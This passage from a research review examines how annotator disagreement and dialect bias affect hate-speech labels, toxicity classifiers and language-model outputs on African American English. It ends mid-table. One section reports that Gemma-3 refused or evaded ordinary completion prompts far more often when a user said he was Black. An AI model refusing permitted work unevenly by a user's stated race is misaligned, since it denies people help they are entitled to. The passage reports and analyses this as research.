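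Small differences between groups of annotators can still change the labels in a dataset. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a post offensive. A majority of three annotators from the first group would call it offensive 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the second. With five annotators the figures are 59% and 41%, so voting has widened a gap of 10 percentage points to almost 19. On posts that nearly everyone judges alike, voting narrows such gaps. Annotators' demographics can therefore explain little of the variation across a whole dataset but still determine the labels of its most disputed posts.

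### Mistakes and disagreements

Whether differing labels are errors depends partly on the instructions. Wang and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* guidelines, which ask annotators to apply a common definition, from *descriptive* ones, which ask for a range of personal judgements. Under prescriptive guidelines, an annotator who departs from the definition has made a mistake, and a single final label makes sense. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement is part of the result, and a majority vote discards it. Sap's team deliberately asked for opinions and gave no definition. Davani and colleagues gave a definition but did not treat any one label as correct.

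Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, define annotation bias without any correct answers. They compare the labels of annotators who have a certain trait with the labels that everyone else gave to the same posts, using two measures:

intensity = (cases the group rated as more hateful − cases it rated as less hateful) ÷ all cases rated differently

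prevalence = cases rated differently ÷ all cases

If a group gives a higher rating in 15 cases out of 100 and a lower one in 5, the intensity is 0.5 and the prevalence 20%. Giorgi and colleagues report widespread differences of this kind in a dataset of about 136,000 labels. Their method does not depend on whose judgement is right, so it is useful for describing a dataset but not for correcting it. If AAE speakers rate a set of tweets as less hateful than other annotators do because they understand the tweets, the method still gives the speakers a negative bias and everyone else an equal positive one.

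Some posts have a correct label. An annotator who takes "his ass" as an insult in an AAE tweet has misunderstood the sentence, and an explanation should change the label. But two people can both understand the post about Black doctors and still disagree about whether it is racist, and explaining the words won't settle that. A platform can write a rule that determines which labels are correct for its own purposes, though people may reasonably object to the rule. Treating every difference between annotators as a legitimate perspective would leave misreadings of AAE in the training data.

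Recruiting by race alone would probably not remove many of those misreadings, but it might help somewhat with anti-Black posts, which Black annotators found slightly more offensive in Sap's first study. Even for those posts, the attitudes that mattered most were racist beliefs, which correlated only weakly with race (−0.19, with Black participants scoring lower) and much more strongly with conservative leaning (0.70).

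Testing applicants on what AAE sentences mean would directly address misreading, and it would not exclude anyone who knows the dialect, whatever their race. Choosing annotators by their politics is harder to defend for a platform that serves the general public, and it may not prevent dialect bias. In the 2019 comparison of Twitter datasets, even the classifier trained on activists' labels treated the two dialects differently.

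Davani and colleagues recommend teams of annotators with varied ideological and social backgrounds. Maurer and colleagues suggest focusing on posts where annotators' backgrounds matter, for example by having many women label posts containing slurs against women. Users of existing datasets can rarely check who labelled them. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 report no demographic information about their annotators, and only three report political leanings.

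## Correcting the classifier or correcting the labels

Developers can respond to biased labels by changing how the classifier learns from them, or by changing the labels and training as usual. Comparing the two remedies gives some evidence of where the bias lies. If classifiers merely exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse, a better training method should help. But if annotators mislabelled many harmless tweets in African American English, a classifier trained on those labels will probably keep flagging such tweets whatever the training method.

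### Hiding dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues kept the labels, because relabelling whole datasets is slow and expensive. They also argued that a classifier could learn to associate AAE with abuse even from perfect labels. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and a second classifier, called the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether it is in AAE. Training works like this:

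1. Train the encoder and the classifier on the abuse labels in the ordinary way.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's output.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and retrain the encoder and the classifier, so that the classifier still predicts the abuse labels but the adversary can only guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

Step 3 minimises this loss, where *L* measures the error of a prediction:

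loss = *α* × *L*(classifier's prediction, abuse label) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(adversary's prediction, 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% probability of being in AAE. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, the term is 0.69 at 50% and 1.20 when the adversary gives either dialect a 90% probability. The team set *α* to 0.05, so hiding the dialect had 19 times the weight of predicting the labels. Much larger values led to overfitting, and values near zero made the classifier much less accurate.

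They tested the classifiers on AAE tweets from the labelled datasets and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly assigned tweets to the "abusive" class (Founta) or the "offensive" class (Davidson).

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, 2018 | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
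| Founta, 2018 | Blodgett corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson, 2017 | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Blodgett corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a "2.2-3.2 percent reduction" in false positives. These figures are percentage points, and they apply only to the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data. That classifier's false positives fell by 13% to 16% in relative terms, while its overall accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 80.3%.

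With the 2017 Davidson data, the method made the results slightly worse. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving only 49 on which the method could improve. That makes the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% unreliable, but it doesn't explain the lack of improvement on the 20,000 tweets from the other corpus. The training data probably contained too few harmless AAE tweets for the classifier to learn to recognise them.

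The method also removed only part of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and when training continued beyond that, the classifier's accuracy at detecting abuse collapsed.

The labels limit how far a classifier can ignore dialect and still agree with them. A classifier whose features contained no trace of dialect would have to flag the same share of tweets in both dialects. Yet annotators labelled 84% of the AAE tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset toxic and 26% of the standard English ones, according to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021). If the classifier flagged 26% of each, it would contradict the labels of at least 58% of the AAE tweets. In principle, this would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, because AAE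 tweets make up only 1.4% of the dataset. In practice, many words that identify AAE also help to identify abuse, so an encoder that loses information about dialect also loses some information about abuse.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried the method on a newer language model, again with Founta and colleagues' data. The adversary's accuracy fell sharply, but the share of AAE tweets wrongly classified as abusive hardly changed, going from 8.9% to 8.7%. The method had more effect when they rebalanced the training data so that both dialects had the same mix of labels. The share wrongly classified as abusive then fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for AAE tweets but rose from 2.3% to 5.8% for white-aligned tweets, so the gap narrowed partly because the classifier made more errors on white-aligned tweets. The share of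 AAE tweets wrongly classified as hateful also rose, from 1.5% to 4.4%.

The opposite approach has also had modest results. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a model to recognise AAE as an extra task, hoping that it would stop confusing the dialect with offensiveness. The false positive rate for offensiveness on AAE texts fell from 37.2% to 35.4%. Training the model instead on four other tasks, such as detecting whether a text is lewd or targets a group, lowered the rate to 33.1% without any information about dialect. For texts not in AAE, the rate was between 18% and 19% in every version. The team acknowledge that they assumed the labels were unbiased.

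### False positives that the test labels hide

Biased labels also distort tests of remedies, for the same reason as in the worked example. A new training method could reduce the measured false positive rate on AAE to zero and still flag every harmless tweet that annotators had mislabelled as hateful. A method that stopped flagging those tweets would look less accurate.

The false positive rate is calculated only on tweets labelled harmless. In Halevy and colleagues' test set from the 2017 Davidson data, annotators had labelled only 13 of 502 African American English tweets harmless, so a single tweet changes the rate by almost 8 percentage points. Halevy and colleagues therefore also compared flag rates, which do not depend on the test labels.

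Their own remedy adds a second classifier, which makes the final decision when the main one flags a tweet that Blodgett and colleagues' estimator classifies as AAE. The team trained the second classifier first on unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect, and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled datasets. On four datasets combined, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, which is within the variation between training runs. The system still flagged AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as standard English ones.

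The team then read all 17 AAE tweets on which one version of the system had disagreed with the annotators. They agreed with the system on six. Annotators had labelled one of these toxic, though it was a harmless tweet about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day. Halevy and colleagues conclude that standard tests understate the benefit of such remedies, but they read only 17 tweets and were judging a system they had developed.

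Some of the other disagreements were real failures. Two of the 17 tweets attacked Black people, and one of those targeted Haitians in particular. The main classifier had flagged both, but the dialect estimator mistook them for AAE and the second classifier did not flag them. When the team trained the system to detect only hate speech, it missed 80% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, up from 52%. The team treat a higher miss rate on AAE as a possible sign that the system is unlearning annotators' bias. It could equally mean that the system misses more abuse, and better test labels would be needed to tell which.

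### Relabelling tweets through translation

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several training methods against a change to the labels. They used Founta and colleagues' data without the spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class.

One method trains the classifier alongside a small model whose only input is the tweet's estimated dialect. This is meant to make the main classifier rely less on dialect, and the team discard the small model after training. The other methods, AFLite and DataMaps, keep only a third of the training data. AFLite removes tweets whose labels simple classifiers predict easily, since these may contain superficial cues. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training, and the team tried keeping the easy, the ambiguous or the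 hard ones.

For the relabelling, they assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English deserve the same label. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations, including "I saw him yesterday" for "I saw his ass yesterday", and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. They changed an annotator's toxic label to harmless if a classifier rated the tweet's translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 were mistakes.

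The table gives each method's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, and its false positive rate on AAE tweets, both measured against the original labels. The last two columns show how many tweets the classifiers flagged in a sample of 12,000 whose authors had stated their race.

| Method | F1 | False positives, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
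| Ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Paired with dialect-only model | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.5 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

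Relabelling gave the fewest false positives on tweets in African American English. It also gave the smallest gap between Black and white authors, 3.7 percentage points compared with 5.4 for ordinary training. Keeping only the hard tweets reduced false positives almost as much but left the gap at 5.3 points.

Relabelling also had the lowest F1 score. Zhou and colleagues warn that this score is not fully reliable, because the test labels are biased too. The classifier may have scored slightly lower because it stopped repeating the annotators' mistakes, or because it learned new ones from the roughly 150 wrong corrections.

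The results support the view that the labels are part of the problem. But every change turned a toxic label on an AAE tweet into a harmless one, so some reduction in flagging was likely even if the procedure had chosen tweets badly. The team do not report a control in which they changed 954 such labels at random. They also left out adversarial training because Xia and colleagues had found only small gains from it, so the two remedies have not been compared on the same test. Even after relabelling, the classifier flagged Black authors 1.5 times as often as white authors, down from 1.7.

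### What gets lost in translation

A translation can change what a tweet means. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Deas, Grieser and colleagues collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, song lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and AAE speakers rewrote them in the English of white Americans. Language models including GPT-3 and GPT-4 then translated the texts in both directions. AAE speakers judged that the models preserved meaning and tone less well when translating out of AAE than into it. ChatGPT turned a line about being wild since "a juvi", meaning since childhood, into one about reckless behaviour since a stay in juvenile detention. When a speaker used the n-word to refer to themselves, GPT-4 interpreted it as referring to someone else.

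The models also removed offensive words, significantly more often when translating out of AAE. Some of these removals are correct, since "his ass" should become "him". The human translators also cut the average number of offensive words per text, from 0.33 to 0.25. But if a model softens a real insult, the relabelling procedure will mark an abusive tweet as harmless.

All four of Zhou and colleagues' example translations replace "ass" or the n-word with something milder, so the procedure may correct for swearing as much as for dialect. It relabelled a tweet asking people to retweet "if you fuck with this", which GPT-3 correctly translated as "if you like this", but not a harmless tweet that used a swear word in telling someone to take a day off, because the translation kept the swear word.

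The classifiers that judged the translations were also biased because they had learned from the same annotators, so they could correct a label only when the translation removed whatever had misled the annotators. GPT-3's training data probably also contained little AAE, and its translations could add toxic language. Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using their method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the data.

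Newer translation results are more encouraging but not conclusive. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that converting questions from standard English to AAE and back changed the meaning of only a small proportion. However, those questions began in standard English, so they lacked the slang and double meanings of real AAE tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a recent Gemini model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of them and gave identical judgements about meaning in 91.3% of cases, but this figure measures agreement between the speakers, not the accuracy of the translations.

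### Mitigation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on reducing bias in toxicity classifiers often focuses on identity words. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), for example, defines the problem as false alarms caused by mentioning groups, so its remedies do not address dialect. The 2026 study of image-generator filters did measure AAE and nearly closed the gap by adding a few correctly labeled dialect prompts. Other recent studies try to reduce dialect bias in general-purpose language models, but use measures other than hate speech.

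*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and requires no retraining. The team fed each model pairs of tweets in AAE and standard English, subtracted the activity for the standard English tweet from the activity for the AAE tweet, and averaged the differences. They then added this average to the four layers that most affected the model's preference between the dialects. Steering strengthens the signal for AAE, whereas Xia and colleagues had tried to remove dialect from their classifier's features.

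Without steering, the models often gave the two versions of a tweet different sentiment labels. Steering raised the rate of agreement in all six models by 4 to 14 percentage points, including from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1. Translation errors explain little of the disagreement. In a separate test without steering, the team kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, and 82% to 95% of the disagreement remained. But a model can give both versions the same wrong label, and the team did not test whether steering makes models less likely to wrongly label tweets as toxic.

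Instructions have been less effective for moderating reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions to a model's instructions changed its justifications more than its decisions. Systems without a written policy in their instructions could not be adjusted this way.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) changed the models' training instead. The models associated AAE tweets with more negative traits than standard English tweets with the same intent, and the gap grew when the two versions were shown side by side. Training the models to score both versions alike significantly reduced the bias across the dataset, but differences remained within individual pairs. In moderation, such differences could still lead a platform to remove an AAE post and keep its standard English equivalent, even if the average scores for the two dialects were equal.

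## Measuring bias in generated text: sentiment and regard

The text a language model generates can also treat groups unequally. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from OpenAI's model GPT-2. The model completed "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", and "The White man worked as" with a list of jobs that ended with president of the United States. Completions vary from one run to the next, so two examples cannot show a pattern. Researchers therefore generate thousands of completions and score them automatically. The scoring tools rely on human judgements, so annotation can bias these results too.

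### Tone and social standing

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect (such as "was known for" and "was regarded as") and five about occupation (such as "worked as" and "earned money by"). They combined each opening with each of six groups (women, men, Black people, white people, gay people and straight people) to make 60 prompts.

Earlier researchers had used *sentiment*, the overall positive or negative tone of a text, to measure bias. A popular sentiment tool called VADER looks up the emotional value of each word in a list and adjusts the total with a few rules. It rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, presumably because none of the words is strongly emotional. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced *regard*, which concerns only how the named group comes across. The two measures can point in opposite directions:

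- "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard.
- "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

The instructions asked annotators to judge how most people would see XYZ, regardless of their own opinion. In the examples, being a doctor raises regard, being an escort lowers it and being a waitress has no effect. Being murdered by a neighbour also has no effect, because it happened to XYZ and is not a characteristic of XYZ. This rule is sensible, but it means a model could describe Black people as murder victims far more often than it does white people and still get equal regard scores for both groups.

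### From 360 labelled texts to a classifier

For each of the 60 prompts, the team picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three that it scored as negative, 360 in all. Three annotators labelled each completion for sentiment and regard. The team replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that annotators' opinions of the group would not affect their labels. Otherwise, annotators might have judged the same job more harshly when a Black person held it, and a classifier trained on their labels would have learned the same bias.

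This precaution removes the most obvious source of bias, but pronouns still reveal gender, as in the example about the pimp, and a stereotyped completion may suggest the missing race. Annotators also decide which jobs lower a person's standing. If a model often describes one group as waitresses, the measured bias depends on whether annotators consider that job neutral or negative.

The annotators agreed fairly well on regard (0.67, where 1 is perfect). The team kept the 302 texts whose majority label was positive, neutral or negative, and dropped those that were mixed or made no sense. The correlations below measure how closely VADER's scores matched the human labels.

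| Comparison | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

People's sentiment labels matched their regard labels very closely for texts about respect, but much less closely for texts about jobs. VADER's scores matched the regard labels less well in both cases because VADER also misjudged sentiment. Its correlation of 0.61 with regard may be too high, because the team had selected only texts that VADER scored as clearly positive or negative, which excluded neutral-sounding sentences like the one about the pimp.

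Sheng and colleagues used 212 of the texts to train a regard classifier based on BERT, 60 to tune it and 30 to test it. It labelled nearly 80% of the test texts correctly, more than 20 percentage points better than the alternatives, but with only 30 texts the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points. With about five texts per group, the test set is also too small to show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on texts about one group than another.

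The team then generated 500 texts per group and context with GPT-2 and another 500 with a Google model from 2016. GPT-2's texts about Black people showed negative regard more often than those about white people in both contexts. For gender, regard was more negative for men in texts about respect and for women in texts about occupation. Google's model was less biased overall, but the comparison does not explain why, because the two models differ in both design and training data.

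Gaps in negative scores were generally wider for regard than for sentiment, which suggests that sentiment tools underestimate bias. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the regard classifier, which the same team later tested on a larger scale. For *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), they collected 7,200 human labels, three per sentence, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the classifier's average scores and people's. The sentences came from prompts with added phrases that push a model towards positive, neutral or negative regard, so they may have been easier to classify than ordinary text.

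### BOLD and prompts from Wikipedia

In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) argued that hand-picked prompts may misrepresent how biased a model is in ordinary use, and may provoke the bias that researchers are looking for. They instead used the beginnings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences as prompts, including 7,657 for comparing racial groups. These 7,657 prompts name a real person instead of a group, as in "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". The team replaced the names with "Person" before scoring the completions.

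They used Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier, along with tools for measuring sentiment, toxicity and other properties. Because the classifier had been trained on texts about only a few groups, they used it only to compare genders and to compare African Americans with European Americans. They tested GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, a model that can write in the style of Wikipedia or either of two Reddit forums.

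| Source of the text | Negative regard, African Americans | Negative regard, European Americans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own sentences | 13.8% | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| BERT | 8.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 30.6% | 30.3% | 0.3 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 25.0% | 25.1% | −0.1 |
| CTRL, opinion forum | 34.1% | 33.2% | 0.9 |
| CTRL, thoughts forum | 32.0% | 31.8% | 0.2 |

Dhamala and colleagues describe a consistent bias against African Americans, and their sentiment and toxicity scores show bias in the same direction. But the gaps in regard are tiny, and chance alone could produce gaps of one or two points in samples of this size (at most 7,657 prompts across the two groups). They write in their summary that most of the models were more biased than Wikipedia, yet Wikipedia's own sentences have the largest gap in negative regard.

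GPT-2 had shown a clear racial gap with the 2019 prompts. The results may differ partly because "The Black man" states a person's race, whereas a name only hints at it, and GPT-2 may not have associated every name with a race. The people in Wikipedia articles are also mostly well known, and the opening words often establish what the sentence is about. BOLD probably gives a better idea of how often the bias appears in encyclopedic text. Its prompts rarely brought out the bias, but that does not show that GPT-2 had none.

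The team asked crowdworkers to check some of the automatic scores. The correlation with human judgements was 0.52 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity. The crowdworkers did not check the regard scores or any texts generated from the prompts about race. The team also warns that crowdworkers' labels are not an absolute standard, because the workers' backgrounds influence them.

### Continuing tweets in AAE

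The prompts from 2019 and those in BOLD test how models write about a group. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020) tests how GPT-2 continues text written in a group's dialect. The researchers collected 2,019 AAE tweets and paid crowdworkers to translate them into standard English. Native AAE speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that 90% had the same meaning. The researchers then removed the last five words of each version, gave GPT-2 the rest and scored the first five words it added.

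They used three sentiment tools: a DistilBERT classifier trained on film reviews, and VADER and TextBlob, whose results they averaged. The table shows the share of endings that the tools scored as negative.

| Tool | Endings | AAE | Standard English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Written by people | 57.7% | 49.9% | 7.8 |
| DistilBERT | Written by GPT-2 | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.6 |
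| VADER and TextBlob | Written by people | 19.7% | 20.3% | −0.6 |
| VADER and TextBlob | Written by GPT-2 | 32.7% | 25.7% | 6.9 |

Groenwold and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 produces more negative text when the prompt is in AAE. The results from all three tools support this to some extent, but they differ on whether GPT-2 adds to the gap between dialects. With DistilBERT, the gap was much smaller for GPT-2's endings than for the ones people had written. With VADER and TextBlob, the gap in the share of negative endings was larger for GPT-2, but the gap in average scores, which range from −1 to 1, was almost the same for people's endings (0.045) and GPT-2's (0.047).

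DistilBERT rated the human endings as negative more often in the AAE version of a tweet, although the two versions were supposed to mean the same thing. This is also a problem for the method, because if GPT-2 continues an AAE tweet in AAE, a classifier like DistilBERT may score the continuation worse for its dialect, even if the content is no more negative.

Crowdworkers compared the quality of GPT-2's two continuations for each pair. They preferred the one in response to standard English in 54.5% of cases and the one in response to AAE in 32.8%. GPT-2 probably did continue AAE less well, and the gap is less likely to reflect only a dislike of AAE or unfamiliarity with it, because the crowdworkers found real AAE fairly convincing. When asked which of the two human endings a machine had probably written, 31% chose the AAE one, compared with 42.1% for GPT-2's endings.

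### Do newer models answer AAE in standard English?

Several studies from 2026 examine whether models that write much better than GPT-2 still favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six open models the opening of an AAE tweet and asked which of two continuations fitted better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

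The study's main test measured only the models' preference between ready-made continuations and, despite the study's title, did not have them edit anyone's writing. Phi-4 chose standard English for 59.9% of the AAE tweets. Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time in the sample used for the steering experiment, before any steering. In that second sample, the models chose AAE more often for AAE tweets (30% to 44%, depending on the model) than for standard English ones (11% to 25%).

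The study also found that all six models assigned higher probabilities to standard English continuations, even after an AAE opening. This is weaker evidence of a preference, because spellings such as "Imma" are rarer than standard ones in most written English and would be less probable in almost any context.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 passages from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, gave models five turns of conversation and asked them to write the next one. They tested small models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. An automatic detector found at least one of five grammatical features of AAE in 5.0% to 7.5% of the 15,000 generated turns, compared with 14% of the 100 real turns.

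With so few real turns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, but even the low end is above the models' rates. The models were given a one-line summary of what to say, written in standard English, which may have influenced their wording. Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising AAE features in the interviews but used them least, so failure to recognise the dialect doesn't fully explain why models answer in standard English.

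It isn't clear whether a chatbot should answer in AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used. But when a model continues or edits text that a user wrote in AAE, switching to standard English replaces the user's voice.

Asking a model to write AAE creates other problems. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write tweets in AAE and invent interviews with African Americans from particular cities. Gemma 2 used "ain't" in the interviews about three times as often as real speakers, while GPT-4o-mini hardly used it. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews per model and found many stereotypes, such as absent fathers, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out of poverty.

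VADER did not detect these stereotypes. On its scale from −1 to 1, sentences averaged 0.135 in real interviews and between 0.146 and 0.260 in the invented ones. The invented interviews scored higher because the models generated cheerful, clichéd stories of overcoming hardship. Regard might not have detected the stereotypes either, because growing up poor or near gangs is a circumstance rather than a characteristic, and joining the army may well raise a person's standing.

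### Dialect compared with stated identity

Haq and Saldías used 2,219 BOLD prompts to compare stating that a user is Black with signalling it by writing the instruction in AAE. Only Gemma-3 refused any prompts. It failed to complete a prompt in 1,743 cases, of which 38 were explicit refusals and the rest were evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt. Some of these replies may have occurred because BOLD prompts are unfinished sentences, and not because of a safety filter. Still, changing "White" to "Black" in the user's description raised the estimated probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

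Out of about 2,200 responses in each condition, Gemma-3 evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 times when the instruction was in standard English and the user said nothing about himself. The drop from 630 to 116 seems to come from leaving out the stated identity, since the model evaded the task no less often in AAE than in standard English when no identity was stated. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which describes AAE as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets around the model's safeguards.

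Haq and Saldías also calculated a gap in negative regard:

gap = negative regard score of the model's text − negative regard score of the Wikipedia original

The gap was 0.005 lower for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white, and 0.006 higher for AAE than for standard English, on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are very small, and they measure how negatively the model writes about the subject of the prompt, which may be a politician or a religion, rather than how it portrays the user. In one example, the response to AAE said that the politician Jesse Jackson Jr. had been convicted of corruption, while the response to a self-described Black user mentioned only vague legal trouble. The first was more negative but also more informative. The study also applied the regard classifier to politics and religion, which BOLD did not do because of the classifier's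 limited training.

The AAE condition used a single invented instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so slang or informality could explain the results as well as dialect could. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and tested two small open models and GPT-5.2. The answers were "yes", "no" or a sum of money, so the team did not need a sentiment or regard tool.

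For each signal, they measured how adding it to a prompt changed the answers. These changes correlated at about 0.66 on average when different signals indicated the same race, and at about 0.98 when the same signal indicated different races. The choice of signal mattered more than the race it was meant to suggest. AAE differed most from the other signals, with an average correlation of about 0.49. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A study that uses only names, or only dialect, can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a study that uses another signal.

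### How reliable are templates and scoring tools?

Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from more models and alternative versions of test datasets. For open-ended text, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) warns that different experimental settings can drastically change the conclusion.

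These criticisms apply to the 2019 study, whose result for gender reversed between the respect and occupation contexts. Its result for race is more robust, because GPT-2's texts about Black people showed more negative regard in both. Sheng and colleagues also checked that their openings were common phrases that led to varied completions. But they wrote all ten openings themselves, and GPT-2's racial gap almost disappeared with BOLD's prompts. The 2019 figures are good evidence that GPT-2 associated Black people with less respected roles, but they don't reliably show how often ordinary users would have seen this.

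Both studies hid group names, which partly addresses doubts about the scoring tools because the names are then less likely to affect the scores. Hiding names doesn't help with dialect, which runs through the whole text, so researchers also need judges who know AAE. In the activation steering study, three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE tweets without knowing which came from the steered models. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%. All three belonged to the research team, however, so independent speakers should repeat the comparison.

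## How biased labels reach text generators: detoxification and reward models

Developers use toxicity classifiers to measure how much toxic text a language model writes and to reduce that amount. If a classifier wrongly scores African American English (AAE) as toxic, a model that writes AAE will appear more toxic than it is, and efforts to make the model safer may lead it to write less AAE. Developers of current chatbots also use reward models, which score whole answers and, like toxicity classifiers, learn from people's judgements.

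### Scoring generated text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models continue web text with toxic text. They took 100,000 English sentences from pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model received the first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Perspective then scored for toxicity. One of the two main metrics is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

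For GPT-2, this share was 88% on prompts that Perspective had rated toxic and 48% on the rest. GPT-3, a much larger model, had similar results. The metric magnifies small errors by the scorer. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly flags 2% of its continuations, each independently of the others. Perspective would flag at least one continuation for 40% of the prompts. If its error rate were 4% on continuations in AAE, the figure for AAE prompts would be 64%.

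Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for web documents. They warned that Perspective's biases limit what tests relying on it can show about any method of reducing toxicity.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind combined three methods of reducing toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell to 1%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. To check whether the remaining high scores reflected actual toxicity, they had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per model. The raters agreed that the methods made the models less toxic. But after the strongest measures, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. In one model's output, 30.2% of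 the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As toxic texts became rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, even if its error rates stayed the same. If a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, false alarms make up 9% of flagged texts when one text in ten is toxic, and 69% when one in 200 is. Developers who keep optimising against the score at that point are mostly training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

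Welbl and colleagues also used tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus as prompts. They compared their unfiltered model with one trained only on documents with very low toxicity scores from Perspective.

| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
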